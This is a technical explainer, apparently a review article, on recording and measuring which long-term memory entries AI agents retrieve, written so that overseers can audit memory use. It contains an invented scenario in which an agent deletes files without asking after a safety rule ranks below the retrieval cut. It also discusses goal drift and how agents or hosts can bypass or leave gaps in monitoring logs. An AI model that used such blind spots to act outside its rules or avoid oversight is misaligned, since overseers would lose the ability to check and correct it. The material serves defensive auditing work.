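# Logging and coverage statistics for auditing what AI agents retrieve from memory

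## How an agent retrieves from memory, and what reading the store leaves out

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task by repeatedly acting and looking at the result. It might run commands, edit files, search the web or send messages. Many agents also have long-term memory, a collection of notes that outlasts any one conversation. The collection soon holds more text than the model can usefully read at once, so a search procedure picks out a few notes at a time. Auditing retrieval means recording which notes reach the model and working out from that record which parts of the memory the agent uses. Reading the notes alone doesn't reveal this, because it depends on how the search works.

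### The agent, the step and the store

*A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines an AI agent as an autonomous or semi-autonomous system driven by a large general-purpose model, with added perception, reasoning, planning, tool use and memory management. The model retains nothing from one call to the next, so before each call the surrounding software (the host) assembles an input from standing instructions, the conversation so far and recent results. The model responds, often with a request to use a tool, and the host carries out the request. One such round is a step, which *Delivered, Not Used* (Xu, Li and Xu, 2026), a study of memory in coding agents, defines as one completed model call with its input, its response and the tool results that follow.

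The memory store is the collection of entries that the agent keeps between steps or sessions. Each entry has its own identifier and holds one item, such as a fact about the user, an instruction, an account of a past episode, or a lesson from a failed attempt. Either the agent writes entries itself or a background process extracts them from its conversations.

Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, puts the relation between store and action into one line:

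$$a_t = \pi_\theta\big(x_t,\ \mathcal{R}(M_t, x_t),\ g_t\big)$$

Here $x_t$ is the latest input (a message or a tool result), $M_t$ is the store, $g_t$ is the agent's current goals, $\mathcal{R}$ is the retriever, and $\pi_\theta$ is the model that produces the action $a_t$. The store appears only inside $\mathcal{R}$, so an entry that the retriever doesn't return has no effect on that action unless the same text appears elsewhere in the input. The model never sees the whole store, unlike someone who reads $M_t$ from end to end.

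A companion formula describes writing, in which the agent's actions and their results update the store. The two form a loop because what the agent retrieves shapes what it does, which shapes what it writes. Du warns that one bad entry can pollute the store for many steps afterwards.

### One retrieval, in order

Retrieval starts with a query. The simplest design uses the latest message word for word, which Du considers a poor choice in many cases. A user who asks "Why did that crash?" needs the crash log from two sessions ago, which may look nothing like the question. Some systems therefore use a language model to rewrite the query, send several queries and merge the results, or add the agent's current subgoal to the search.

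The retriever then scores entries against the query, usually by means of embeddings. An embedding model turns a piece of text into a long list of numbers, and its training pushes texts on similar subjects towards similar lists. Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Keep It InMind*, used one model that produces 384 numbers for each text and a larger one that produces 3,072. Each list is easiest to picture as an arrow in a space with that many dimensions. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two arrows:

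$$\cos(q, m) = \frac{q \cdot m}{\lVert q \rVert\, \lVert m \rVert}$$

The numerator multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the products. Dividing by the product of the arrows' lengths means that only direction affects the score. In two dimensions, the arrows (3, 4) and (4, 3) point in nearly the same direction and score 24 / (5 × 5) = 0.96, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) are at right angles and score 0. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), a survey of multi-agent systems, calls ranking by cosine similarity the most widely adopted baseline.

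This kind of score measures how closely an entry's subject matches the query, not whether the entry is true, important, or a rule the agent must obey. Some retrievers also score entries on other things, such as how recent they are or how important a language model rated them, and this favours some entries over others whatever the query.

In a large store, the retriever doesn't score every entry exactly. Du describes approximate nearest-neighbour search as the default, often combined with keyword search and filters on date or task. Approximate search saves time by examining only the promising regions of the search space. Any entry the retriever scores is a candidate, even if the retriever doesn't return it.

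Under a top-k rule, the retriever then returns the k highest-ranked entries and drops the rest. A pipeline may drop entries more than once. In *Memory Tax*, He, Zhoubian and colleagues (2026) compared eleven memory systems with plain retrieval over the raw chat history. In their version of plain retrieval, a keyword method and an embedding method each return their best passages, another model reorders the combined list, and roughly the top half goes to the model that answers. A passage can be dropped during the initial retrieval or after the reordering.

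With k set to 10, He and colleagues found that the answering model saw about 2% of the text on a benchmark whose history runs to about 106,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). On a longer version of the same benchmark, with histories of about 1,044,000 tokens and the same k, it saw 0.2%. Both shares come to some 2,100 tokens. When k is fixed, the share of the store that the model sees shrinks as the store grows. The share is much larger for short histories, reaching 26% on a benchmark whose histories average 25,000 tokens.

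The number of entries retrieved, k, matters a good deal for performance. Setting it too low or too high can reduce accuracy, so a developer can't simply raise it until nothing important is missed. He et al. raised k from 5 to 15 for a system named A-Mem, and its accuracy on the benchmark with 106,000-token histories rose from 73% to 84%. For another system, PlugMem, they lowered k from 30 to 15, and accuracy rose from 63.6% to 75.8%, presumably because the extra entries had been crowding out the useful ones.

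Last, the host places the returned text in the model's input. An entry counts as delivered only at this point, and entries can be cut or left out here too. Xu and colleagues distinguish full exposure, where the whole entry reaches the input, from clipped exposure, where a length limit leaves only its beginning. In *Delivery, Not Storage*, Saha (2026) put four notes relevant to a coding agent's task in its store and had the host insert a short index of them at launch. The index had a size limit, and one of the four notes didn't fit.

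### Four mechanisms and two routes

Ranking and cutting is the commonest way to choose entries, but other mechanisms often sit beside it. He and colleagues sort them into four types:

| Mechanism | How it chooses entries | Systems that use it, of eleven |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking | Scores entries against the query and returns the best | 11 |
| Matching | Selects entries by keyword or by a filter on their metadata | 3 |
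| Expansion | Starts from entries already found and follows links to related ones | 4 |
| Persistence | Puts certain entries, such as a user profile, in the input every time | 2 |

Four of the eleven systems rely on ranking alone. The others combine ranking with one or two other mechanisms, so whether an entry is retrieved doesn't depend only on its score. An entry with a poor score can still be retrieved because a high-ranking entry links to it, or because it belongs to a profile that the host always includes.

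Published descriptions of the same system sometimes disagree. He and colleagues say that A-Mem uses only ranking, while *RecMem* (2026), a paper on a different memory system, describes A-Mem as finding one note by embedding search and then following its links to others. The difference is probably due to versions and settings. An auditor therefore has to check what the deployed retriever does and can't rely on the product's name.

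The host may insert memory on a schedule, or the agent may decide to call a search tool. The three systems that Xu and colleagues studied differ in this respect. In MemGovern, the agent uses one tool to search, which returns previews of the ten best-matching cards, and a second tool to open a single card in full. Mem0's host searches with the text of the task at the start and puts the results in the system message, where they stay for the whole task, though the agent can search again later. TencentDB Agent Memory inserts a block of working principles, an index of documents and a catalogue of skills into every model call, and the agent decides whether to open any of the documents.

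*Beyond Individual Intelligence* points out that an agent can't control what inserted memory arrives or when. If memory is behind a search tool instead, the agent may never search it. In one of Saha's runs, the store held the same four relevant notes, the search tools worked and the workspace instructions mentioned them, but the agent made no memory calls in 114 turns. This was a single run in a small study by one researcher, so it can't establish how often this happens, but it shows that an agent can receive nothing from memory even when the store holds relevant notes and the retriever works.

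### A rule in third place

Suppose an agent looks after a company's build server, and k is set to 2. A user writes, "Free up some space on the build server." The retriever embeds the message and scores the entries in the store. The entries and scores here are invented.

| Rank | Entry | Score | Delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Old build folders take up most of the disk on the build server | 0.82 | Yes |
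| 2 | The nightly job fails when the build server has under 10 GB free | 0.81 | Yes |
| 3 | Ask before deleting files | 0.79 | No |
| 4 | The user prefers short status reports | 0.34 | No |

The model receives a hint about what to delete and a reason to hurry, but not the rule. If it deletes the folders without asking, it has disobeyed an instruction that was in its memory but not in its input. Anyone who opened the store would find "ask before deleting files" and would reasonably conclude that the model had received that rule.

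Nothing in the system corrects this over time. If the same message comes in next week and the store and retriever haven't changed, the retriever returns the same two entries. The store usually grows, and each new note about disks and build folders is another candidate for the two places, while the rule's score for this message stays at 0.79. The rule's rank can therefore fall as entries accumulate, and it can rise only if an entry above it is removed.

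*A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (2026), which concerns safety constraints that agents overlook across turns, includes a similar benchmark case. A user tells the agent to back up a data file before deleting it. Later the user asks the agent to resume the task and delete the file, but doesn't repeat the condition. One method the paper compares is a keyword search that adds the three best-matching earlier messages to the request. Such a search could match the condition in this case because it names the file. It would have less to match in a general rule such as "ask before deleting files", which names no specific file or server and has to compete with entries that mention the server in question.

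Checking that a rule is still in memory catches only some failures. Du imagines an agent that repeatedly summarises its history until the instruction "never call the production database directly" drops out of the summary. A reader who knew the rule could catch that by looking for it. The same check would find no problem with the deletion rule on the build server, which is intact, correctly worded and easy to find.

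### What the store can't tell an overseer

Asking an agent what it remembers is a weak test of retrieval, because the agent may recall a fact when asked for it directly but miss it when another request depends on it. Li and colleagues built a benchmark of 125 tasks around this weakness. Each task puts a personal fact in a long series of conversations and later asks two questions. The first asks for the fact directly, and the second doesn't resemble the fact but depends on it for the right answer. For example, a user who owns a cat asks about lilies for a centrepiece, and many lilies are toxic to cats. An embedding model places "cat" and "lily" far apart because ordinary text treats them as separate topics.

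Across six memory systems, each with a smaller and a larger embedding model, the agents answered the direct question correctly in 76% to 100% of tasks. On the indirect request, the fact reached the model's input in only 0.8% to 12%. The larger embedding model raised that figure for every system but left most of the gap. The same model answered 84% of the indirect requests correctly when it was given the fact, so lack of knowledge doesn't explain the gap. The tasks were hard by design, because Li and colleagues had discarded 700 of 1,000 candidates in which the fact and the request were too obviously similar. Retrieval would work better on everyday requests. But an overseer can learn very little about retrieval on indirect requests by asking the direct question, because "what am I allergic to?" is itself an excellent search query.

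Inspecting the store has a similar limit. *Where the Evidence Lives* (2026), an audit of what AI companions claim about themselves, observes that users who can view a memory store see only its contents at one moment, not what the system discarded or whether it ever reinforced an entry.

This matters most to anyone worried that an agent's aims may change as its memory fills. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (Lam, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the term goal drift for behaviour that moves away from the original instructions because of biases accumulated in memory, even though the instructions and the model haven't changed. The paper is conceptual and doesn't measure how often this happens, but experiments such as those in *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) test whether agents drift when their context comes from a run with the opposite goal.

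Lam and colleagues distinguish goal drift from semantic drift, in which repeated summarising distorts a fact. In their example, a liking for mildly spicy food becomes a love of very spicy food after a few rewrites. A reader can find semantic drift by comparing old and new versions of an entry, but goal drift may not show in the text of any entry. A hundred entries recording that a quick fix pleased the user may each be accurate and harmless. Their effect on the agent depends on how many of them it retrieves together, how often, and whether it ever retrieves the entry about careful testing with them.

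A plain-text store is attractive for oversight because a person can read, correct and delete its entries, which is hard to do with a model's weights. But an overseer who only reads the store can be wrongly alarmed by a worrying entry or wrongly reassured by a safety rule, since either may always rank too low to influence the agent. The agent can also drift when nobody edits the store, because a new kind of task brings new queries, which can retrieve entries the agent had not been using.

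A log of which entries are delivered to the model closes part of this gap. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, reports that little work exists on auditing how agents use their records, and that most of it is shallow. It adds that where a system keeps no trail for each action, an auditor can only guess afterwards which record caused a behaviour. With such a trail, the auditor can see which entries make up so large a share of deliveries that the agent in effect relies on them, and which are never delivered, however sensible they look in the store. The auditor can also see whether different entries are reaching the model than in the last period, or the same ones more or less often.

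## What to record at each step

A retrieval log records, at each step, what the retriever searched for, which entries it scored and which of them reached the model. It needs a record for every step, even when the agent retrieved nothing. In Saha's run of 114 turns without a memory call, a logger that writes only when a search happens would have produced an empty file, which an auditor couldn't distinguish from the empty file of a crashed logger. Empty steps are also needed to calculate how often an entry is delivered, because 40 deliveries are a lot in 50 steps but very few in 5,000.

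### One record, field by field

If the build-server agent from the earlier example has k set to 2 and a user asks it to free up some space, a record of that step might look like this (all values are invented):

| Field | Value | What an auditor can work out from it |
|---|---|---|
| Session and step | Session 412, step 7 | Which task the retrieval belonged to, and what the agent did next |
| Model call | Call 88213 | Which request to the model contained the text |
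| Time | 5 October 2026, 09:14:03 UTC | Which period the step falls in |
| Query | "Free up some space on the build server", copied from the user's message | What the retriever searched for, and where the wording came from |
| Retriever | Version 2.3 | Whether a change in ranking followed a software update |
| Embedding model | embed-small, version 4 | Whether scores from two dates are comparable |
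| Settings | k = 2; filter removes expired entries | Which rules kept entries out |
| Store | 212 entries, 205 of them eligible; membership list 1093 | Which entries the retriever could have returned |

The record also contains the candidates:

| Rank | Entry | Content hash | Score | Outcome | Position in the input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 031 (old build folders) | 9c1f… | 0.82 | Delivered in full | System message, first memory entry |
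| 2 | 118 (nightly job) | 4ab0… | 0.81 | Delivered in full | System message, second memory entry |
| 3 | 007 (ask before deleting) | 77d2… | 0.79 | Below the cut | None |
| 4 | 055 (short status reports) | e310… | 0.34 | Below the cut | None |

The step, the time and the delivered entries are enough for counting deliveries. The other fields are there to explain the counts.

The log should keep the query exactly as the retriever received it, since a language model may have rewritten the user's message first. If the retriever misses a stored rule because of a bad rewrite, the developer has to fix the rewriting step, but if the query was in the user's own words, the problem is more likely in the ranking.

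The log includes a content hash because an entry's text can change while its identifier stays the same. For example, someone might edit "Ask before deleting files" in August so that it applies only to files over 1 GB. If the log held only identifiers, an auditor couldn't tell from it which deliveries contained the old rule and which contained the new one. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns text of any length into a short string of fixed length, and changing a single character gives a different string. Two deliveries with the same hash therefore contained the same text, for all practical purposes. A hash can't be turned back into text, so the old wording must be stored elsewhere.

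Position matters because models don't use all parts of a long input equally well. Du cites research in which models recalled information from the middle of a long context less reliably than from the beginning or end. Two entries delivered equally often may therefore have had unequal chances of affecting the agent.

The store field supplies the denominator for coverage, the share of eligible entries that reach the model at least once in a period. An entry that the agent wrote on Friday couldn't have reached the model on Monday, and the filter excludes expired entries. The log can hold each creation, edit and deletion as a separate event, which avoids the waste of copying 205 identifiers into every record. An auditor can replay these events to rebuild the store as it was at any step.

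Regular snapshots of the store are a weaker substitute because, as Xu and colleagues note, they show only the net change between two captures. If the agent writes, uses, and deletes an entry between two snapshots, neither will contain it.

### Candidates just below the cut

The rule about deleting files missed delivery by very little. An auditor can measure how much by subtracting an entry's score from the lowest score that made the cut:

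$$\text{margin}_i = s_{(k)} - s_i$$

Here $s_i$ is the score of entry $i$ and $s_{(k)}$ is the score of the entry in place k. The margin is 0.81 − 0.79 = 0.02 for the rule and 0.81 − 0.34 = 0.47 for the note about status reports. A log of delivered entries alone omits both, so it doesn't show this difference. Raising k to 3 would have delivered the rule, while the note about status reports was irrelevant to this step.

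Margins become more useful when tracked over weeks. Suppose the rule keeps scoring about 0.79 on requests of this kind while its rank slips from third to ninth. New entries are then outranking it, and merging duplicates might bring it back. If its score falls instead, new entries aren't the cause, and the auditor should check the queries, the embedding model or the wording of the rule. A log without candidates can't distinguish the two cases, because it shows zero retrievals of the rule in both.

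An auditor can also use the logged candidates from ten thousand past steps to work out what the retriever would have returned with k set to 3, without running the agent again. Each result applies only to its own step, because an extra entry might have changed what the agent did and therefore what it searched for next. In a pipeline like the one He and colleagues used, where another model reorders the first results, the log also needs the scores from both stages.

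If the log keeps only the top 20 candidates, an auditor cannot tell an entry ranked 21st from one that the approximate search never examined. For a few very important entries, such as safety rules, a developer could have the retriever compute and log a score at every step, whatever their rank, so that their margins are always available.

### Why a counter isn't enough

A cheaper design keeps a counter on each entry, perhaps with the date of its last retrieval. Let $d_{i,t}$ be 1 if entry $i$ reached the model at step $t$, and 0 otherwise. The counter holds only the sum:

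$$c_i = \sum_t d_{i,t}$$

An event log stores each $d_{i,t}$ separately, so auditors can compute the counters from it. They can't reconstruct the log from the counters, because many different histories produce the same totals.

Suppose two entries have each reached the model 60 times. One, about a database migration, did so in the spring and hasn't since. The other, about a disk fault, did so in 60 consecutive steps of a single task last week, because the host inserted it before every call. Their counts are the same, although the first has fallen out of use and the second has barely been used. The counts also don't show which queries brought up an entry, or whether a note recommending quick fixes ever arrived together with the one about careful testing.

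Counters also accumulate errors that an auditor can't remove later. When a model call fails and the host retries it, a counter may go up twice, whereas an auditor with an event log can exclude the failed call. When someone edits an entry, its counter combines deliveries of the old and new text. If the counter is stored in the entry, deleting the entry also deletes its count, which inflates the remaining entries' shares of past deliveries.

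### Three places to put the recorder

A developer can record retrieval where the memory store returns search results, inside the agent framework (the software that runs the agent's loop), or at the model-API boundary, where the finished request is sent to the model.

| Recording point | What it captures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| The store's interface | Queries, filters, candidates, scores, size of the store | Cuts that the host makes after the search; memory that the agent reads by another route; text that stays in the input for later steps |
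| The agent framework | Sessions, steps, tool calls, the origin of each search | Text that other software adds after the request has left the framework; scores that the memory library doesn't pass on |
| The model-API boundary | The exact text of each request, in order | Queries made by the host, candidates below the cut, the state of the store, and usually the identifiers of entries |

A recorder at the store's interface is easy to build because it only has to wrap one search function. But it records what the store returned, which can differ from what the model received. In Saha's experiment, it could have logged all four notes as returned, although one didn't fit in the index. With Mem0, the results of the opening search stay in the input for the whole task, so the recorder would log them once even though the model receives them at every step.

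Some agents can bypass the search function. Xu and colleagues report that in TencentDB Agent Memory, the agent opens stored documents with the same kind of shell commands it would use on any other file.

The agent framework has the best view of steps and sessions, but its saved history may be incomplete. Some frameworks insert memory into an outgoing request without keeping it in the conversation history, and TencentDB's memory comes from a proxy between the agent and the model. An auditor who read only the saved conversation would miss that text.

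A recorder at the model-API boundary captures the request as sent, but it can't distinguish memory entries from other text in the request unless they are marked. It also misses entries that were considered but not selected. An adequate log therefore has to combine the candidates recorded at the store with the delivered text recorded at the model-API boundary.

### How MemUse joins the two

MemUse, the software Xu and colleagues built for their study of coding agents, records a run, and another language model then judges whether the agent used each memory entry it received. The recording part works without the judge and is the most detailed published design among the sources here for tying an entry to a particular model call.

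A component called the memory bridge connects to the agent framework and the memory system through adapters, and logs each creation, update, search and delivery. For each delivery, it lists the placements. A placement is a piece of memory text at one location in the request, such as the system message or a tool result. Each placement has a proof, which can be a path to the location and a hash of the text that should be there.

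The other component, the trajectory recorder, sits at the model-API boundary and copies requests and responses as it forwards them. It checks that the text at the location named in the proof has the right hash in the real request. If it does, the recorder links the delivery to that call, which Xu and colleagues term the consuming call. If the call also completed a step, the delivery belongs to that step. A delivery that the recorder can't link may get a provisional step from neighbouring records, but MemUse doesn't pass it to the judge on that basis.

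The recorder also separates the agent's language model calls from the memory system's. Memory systems often call a language model themselves, for instance to extract facts from a conversation, and counting those calls as steps would inflate every denominator in the coverage statistics.

Next, MemUse determines whether each entry was exposed in full or clipped. An entry counts as clipped only if at least its first eight characters appear in a placement. Clipping can seriously change an entry's meaning. For example, if a length limit cuts off "Delete old logs only after the user has confirmed" after "logs", the instruction no longer requires confirmation.

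MemUse first looks for an exact match. If that fails, it undoes common encodings, such as the line numbers that a file viewer adds, and tries again. Finally, it ignores differences in spacing, but only for simple text where spacing is unlikely to affect the meaning. If nothing matches, exposure is unknown. This can happen when the host paraphrases an entry before inserting it. An auditor should keep unknown exposure as a separate category, because counting these entries as delivered or undelivered would be a guess.

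A host may insert the same two entries before each of 30 model calls, which produces 30 deliveries in the log. MemUse groups these deliveries into one injection span if the entries, their order, their placements and their exposure are identical and an earlier copy is still visible in the input. Every delivery in the span after the first is a restatement. If the framework trims the entries from the conversation and they come back later, a new span begins because the text had left the agent's input. The recorder therefore has to log every removal or rewriting of earlier messages.

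Counting deliveries instead of spans makes a large difference to the total. In the runs that Xu and colleagues recorded, 78.2% of Mem0's deliveries and 88.4% of TencentDB's were restatements, so counting every delivery gives a total between four and five times the number of spans for Mem0, and between eight and nine times for TencentDB. The number of deliveries measures how often the text was in front of the model, while the number of spans measures how often memory brought in something that wasn't already there. An auditor can compute both if the log keeps every delivery and marks the restatements.

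If a proof is missing, duplicated or invalid, or if the input of a consuming call has gaps, MemUse marks every non-empty span it had linked to a step in that run as an error and doesn't judge it. This makes sense for judging how an agent used a memory, because the judge needs to know everything else the agent could see. It is probably too strict for counting deliveries, where an auditor could keep the intact records and report how many failed.

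Some memory systems blend several entries into a newly written answer, and MemUse can then record the answer but not which entries went into it. The bridge also depends on adapters for particular frameworks and memory systems, so a new combination may need new code. Xu and colleagues used the design on 8,000 runs of coding tasks, which shows that it works at some scale in a research setting. A company's live system, with many frameworks and frequent updates, would be a harder test.

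### OpenTelemetry's names for retrieval and memory

Many developers will use OpenTelemetry rather than build their own recorder. OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that defines common names and formats for monitoring data so that different tools can exchange it. Its basic unit is also called a span, but here the word means a timed record of one operation, with named attributes attached. Linked spans form a trace. Greptime (2026), a database company, points out that this kind of tracing had spans for web requests and database calls but none for running an agent. OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI add spans for agent runs.

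OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* includes a span for retrieval. The only attribute that every retrieval span must have is the operation name. Some others, such as a data source identifier, are required when they apply. The query text and the list of retrieved documents are both "Opt-In", so a system omits them unless someone turns them on. When the list is on, each document should have an identifier and a score. An auditor may therefore be unable to tell which entries were retrieved, even from a span that fully complies with the conventions.

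Even with everything turned on, the retrieval span lacks several fields of the build-server record. It has no attribute for an entry's version, the entry's position in the model's input, or the size and membership of the store. It has a single list of retrieved documents and can't mark which ones the host later dropped. A developer can add custom attributes for all of these, but other tools won't be able to interpret them.

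OpenTelemetry describes the retrieval span's `top_k` attribute as a sampling setting. In text generation, `top_k` is the number of likeliest next tokens the model may choose from, but on a retrieval span it looks like the number of entries to return. Different developers could easily record different numbers there, so an auditor should check what the value means before relying on it.

To see the delivered text, an auditor has to check the span for the model call. It can hold the input messages in the order the host sent them, again only if someone opts in. The conventions allow the recording software to filter or shorten these messages. If the software shortens an entry that the model received in full, the record could look exactly as if the host had clipped it. The conventions also mention services that keep the conversation on the provider's side, such as AWS Bedrock's agent sessions. With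 such a service, a request may contain little more than the newest message, and a recorder at the model-API boundary would miss any memory text the provider already holds.

Newer logging conventions cover memory directly. Latitude's *Memory*, the documentation for a commercial monitoring service, lists operations for creating, updating, deleting and searching memory records, and for creating and deleting whole stores. The attributes logged for these operations include identifiers for the store and the record, the search query, the number of records affected or returned, and the records' content. Logging all of these comes close to having a recorder at the store's interface.

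Latitude uses these spans to build a history for each record. Every write saves the full new text, so an auditor can compare versions, and every read appears with the query that matched, the number of tokens returned and the user. The history contains only what the developer's code sends. If search results arrive without identifiers, Latitude puts them all in one group, and an auditor can't tell which record the agent read. If someone edits an entry directly in the database without sending a span, the history misses the change. A logged read shows that the store returned the record, but the text may not have reached the model.

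The conventions are still changing. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, reports that the project moved them to their own repository in June 2026. They had the status "Development" there and no official release as of 21 August. OpenTelemetry's *Moved*, a notice on the old page, names the new repository, semantic-conventions-genai, and warns that nobody maintains the old page any more. OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI*, the older list of attributes, still shows the names for retrieval but has none for memory, so a developer who works from it would miss the memory operations. Since names may change again, each log should include the version of the conventions it follows. Wang adds that the framework or an add-on has to produce the spans for an agent's operations.

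*Always-On Agents* found that researchers working on agent memory have been slow to take an interest in such records. Du lists governance among five design aims for agent memory, but defines it as respecting privacy, supporting deletion requests and complying with an organisation's policies, all of which a system could do without recording what the agent read. According to Xu and colleagues, recent methods for diagnosing memory in detail mostly rely on reference answers prepared in advance or on extra controlled runs, which an auditor of a working agent usually doesn't have. Exceptions include Hindsight Memory-PRM, a 2026 method that uses retrieval logs and other evidence to assign credit to individual entries. Companies may well keep logs that they don't write papers about.

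### Altered and missing records

An auditor also has to trust that nobody has changed the log. The usual safeguard is a hash chain, in which the hash of each record depends on the one before:

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1} \,\Vert\, r_i)$$

Here $r_i$ is the $i$th record, $H$ is a hash function, and the double bar means joining two pieces of data end to end. If someone edits record 500, its hash and every later hash no longer match. The same happens if someone removes a record from the middle or swaps two records.

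A person who controls the whole log can still edit a record and recompute every hash. The logger should therefore regularly send the latest hash to an outside party, such as an auditor. A rewritten chain would then not match the auditor's copy. Records added since the last hash was sent remain exposed, because deleting them leaves a shorter chain that is still valid.

The hash chain covers only the records the logger wrote. If the logger is off during step 501, the record for step 502 links to the record for step 500, and every hash is still valid. A gap in the step numbers would reveal the omission only if the host assigns the numbers, because a logger that numbers its own records will label step 502 as 501.

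An auditor therefore needs a second count that doesn't depend on the logger, such as the model provider's usage figures. Suppose the provider counts 10,000 calls in a month, after the auditor has removed failed calls and those made by the memory system, and the log has 9,940 steps. Any entry might then have reached the model in up to 60 unrecorded steps. This hardly matters for an entry with 4,000 recorded deliveries, but an entry with none can only be reported as "delivered at most 60 times", not "never delivered". The missing steps also may not be a random sample, since they could all come from one kind of task that crashes the logger or from a helper process that never loaded it.

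Deliberate sampling causes the same problem on a larger scale. Monitoring systems often keep only a fraction of their traces to save space, and OpenTelemetry lists attributes that software should set early because they can affect which traces are kept. Suppose a system keeps 10% of traces at random. An entry that reached the model in five separate traces then has a 0.9⁵, or about 59%, chance of being missing from the log. Sampling may be good enough for finding the entries that reach the model most often, but it is a poor way to identify entries that never do.

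Where the recorder sits affects how easily a call can bypass it. If the recorder sits at the model-API boundary and is the only component with the model's API key, the host can't call the model without going through it. Memory reads are harder to capture when the agent can run shell commands, because it may be able to read the memory files directly. The text would then appear only as a tool result in the next request, and the auditor would have to match it against the store to recognise it as memory.

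## Measuring which entries dominate retrieval

Once a log covers nearly every step, an auditor can count how often each entry reached the model. The counts are usually uneven, and several of the statistics that describe how uneven they are come from economics, where they measure income inequality. These statistics are easy to compute, but they depend on the size of the store, the value of k and the questions users ask, so a single figure means little on its own.

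### Ten entries over fifty steps

An entry's retrieval share is its delivery count, $c_i$, as a fraction of all deliveries:

$$p_i = \frac{c_i}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} c_j}$$

Here $N$ is the number of eligible entries, including those with a count of zero.

Suppose the build-server agent has ten entries, k is 2, and an auditor looks at 50 steps. That makes 100 deliveries. In this invented case, they fall as follows:

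| Entry, from least to most delivered | Deliveries | Running share of all deliveries |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0% |
| 2 | 0 | 0% |
| 3 | 0 | 0% |
| 4 | 2 | 2% |
| 5 | 3 | 5% |
| 6 | 5 | 10% |
| 7 | 10 | 20% |
| 8 | 15 | 35% |
| 9 | 25 | 60% |
| 10 | 40 | 100% |

The busiest entry has a retrieval share of 40%. The top-10% share is the share of deliveries that went to the busiest tenth of the entries. With ten entries, that is one entry, so the figure is again 40%. In a store of 500, it would cover the 50 busiest. The max/median ratio divides the highest count by the median. The two middle counts here are 3 and 5, so the median is 4 and the ratio is 10. If more than half of the entries never reach the model, the median is 0 and the ratio is undefined.

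The Lorenz curve plots the last column of the table against the share of entries counted so far. If every entry had the same count, the curve would be a straight diagonal. In this example it hugs the bottom of the graph, reaching only 5% of deliveries at the halfway point, and then climbs steeply. The Gini coefficient is the area between the diagonal and the curve, divided by the whole area under the diagonal. Sinha, Mall and Roy (2024), in *Exploring the Nexus Between Retrievability and Query Generation Strategies*, give a formula that needs no graph:

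$$G = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{N} (2i - N - 1)\, c_i}{N \sum_{i=1}^{N} c_i}$$

The counts must be sorted from lowest to highest. With ten entries, the weights $2i - N - 1$ run −9, −7, −5 and so on up to 9, so the lower counts get negative weights and the higher counts get positive ones. The numerator is 636 and the denominator is 10 × 100, so the Gini is 0.636. The Gini also equals half the average difference between the counts of two entries picked at random, divided by the mean count. Here the average difference is 12.72, allowing the same entry to be picked twice, and the mean count is 10, which again gives 0.636.

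Software doesn't always use this formula. *Measuring the retrievability of digital library content using analytics data* (Jahani, Azzopardi and Sanderson, 2024) divides by $N - 1$ instead of $N$, which gives 0.707 for the same ten counts. The difference is negligible in a large store but big enough to mislead in a small one. Computing the Gini from the delivery records alone is a worse mistake, because those records omit the three entries that never reached the model. The Gini of the remaining seven is only 0.48.

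Textbooks give 1 as the upper limit, which the coefficient approaches when a single entry takes everything. That can't happen here, because an entry can reach the model only once per step and each step delivers two. The most unequal outcome is that the same two entries arrive every time, and the Gini is then

$$G_{\max} = 1 - \frac{k}{N} = 1 - \frac{2}{10} = 0.8$$

A value of 0.636 is about 80% of the maximum. In a store of 500 entries with k set to 5, the maximum is 0.99, so an auditor can ignore it.

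In a large store, the Gini coefficient can be high simply because there have been few deliveries. If 1,000 entries share 100 deliveries, at least 900 of them get none, so the Gini is at least 0.9 even when no entry is delivered twice. A high value in the first week of logging may mean only that there hasn't been time for more entries to come up.

The Gini also doesn't show the shape of the distribution. Suppose two stores each run for 45 steps with k set to 2. In one, a single entry is delivered at every step and the other nine are delivered five times each. In the other, six entries are delivered 15 times each and four are never delivered. Both have a Gini of exactly 0.4, but one has an entry with half of all deliveries and the other has no dominant entry. The top-10% share separates them (50% against 17%), so it is worth reporting alongside the Gini. Jahani and colleagues add the Hoover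 index, the share of deliveries that would have to move to other entries to make all counts equal. It is 0.5 for the ten-entry example and is probably easier to explain to a manager than the Gini.

### Where the method comes from

Counting of this kind began in information retrieval, the field that studies search engines. In *Retrievability*, Azzopardi and Vinay (2008) pointed out that researchers had long judged search systems by effectiveness and efficiency, but that a system also affects which documents people can find at all. They proposed measuring how retrievable a system makes each document, and tried the measure on two standard test collections.

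The idea came from transport planning, where accessibility means how many jobs or shops a person can reach from a given place at a given cost. Azzopardi and Vinay (2024), in *Accessibility in Information Retrieval*, a short paper from 2008 that they later posted online, compare a query to a bus route. The ranked results are the stops along the route, and a user rides only so far before getting off. A document is accessible if many likely routes reach it early. In symbols:

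$$r(d) = \sum_{q \in Q} o_q \cdot f(\text{rank}_{dq})$$

Here $Q$ is the set of possible queries, $o_q$ is how likely a user is to send query $q$, and $f$ depends on where document $d$ ranks for that query. In the simplest version, $f$ is 1 if the document ranks at or above a cutoff and 0 otherwise. Another version sets $f$ to 1 divided by the rank, raised to an adjustable power, so a document counts for less the further down it appears.

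An agent's delivery count is close to the simple version, which has no discount for rank. The queries are those the agent sent, each weighted by how often it was sent, and the cutoff is k, minus any entries the host dropped afterwards. A rank discount suits a human, who may stop reading after the third result, but a model receives all k entries at once. The choice between versions may not matter much, since Sinha and colleagues report that earlier studies found them highly correlated.

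The formula does not account for relevance, so a document scores the same for a search it answers perfectly as for one where it is useless. The measure therefore describes what the retriever tends to return, and an auditor has to judge separately whether that tendency is good.

### Song and Cai's synthetic world

Song and Cai (2027) applied similar statistics to agents in *Heavy-Tailed Memory Traces in Long-Horizon Language Agents*, a paper for a May 2027 conference. Their main test bed is an artificial world in the form of a graph, where nodes are states the agent can be in and links are moves between them. The agent stores its moves as memories and retrieves some of them to predict where its next action will lead.

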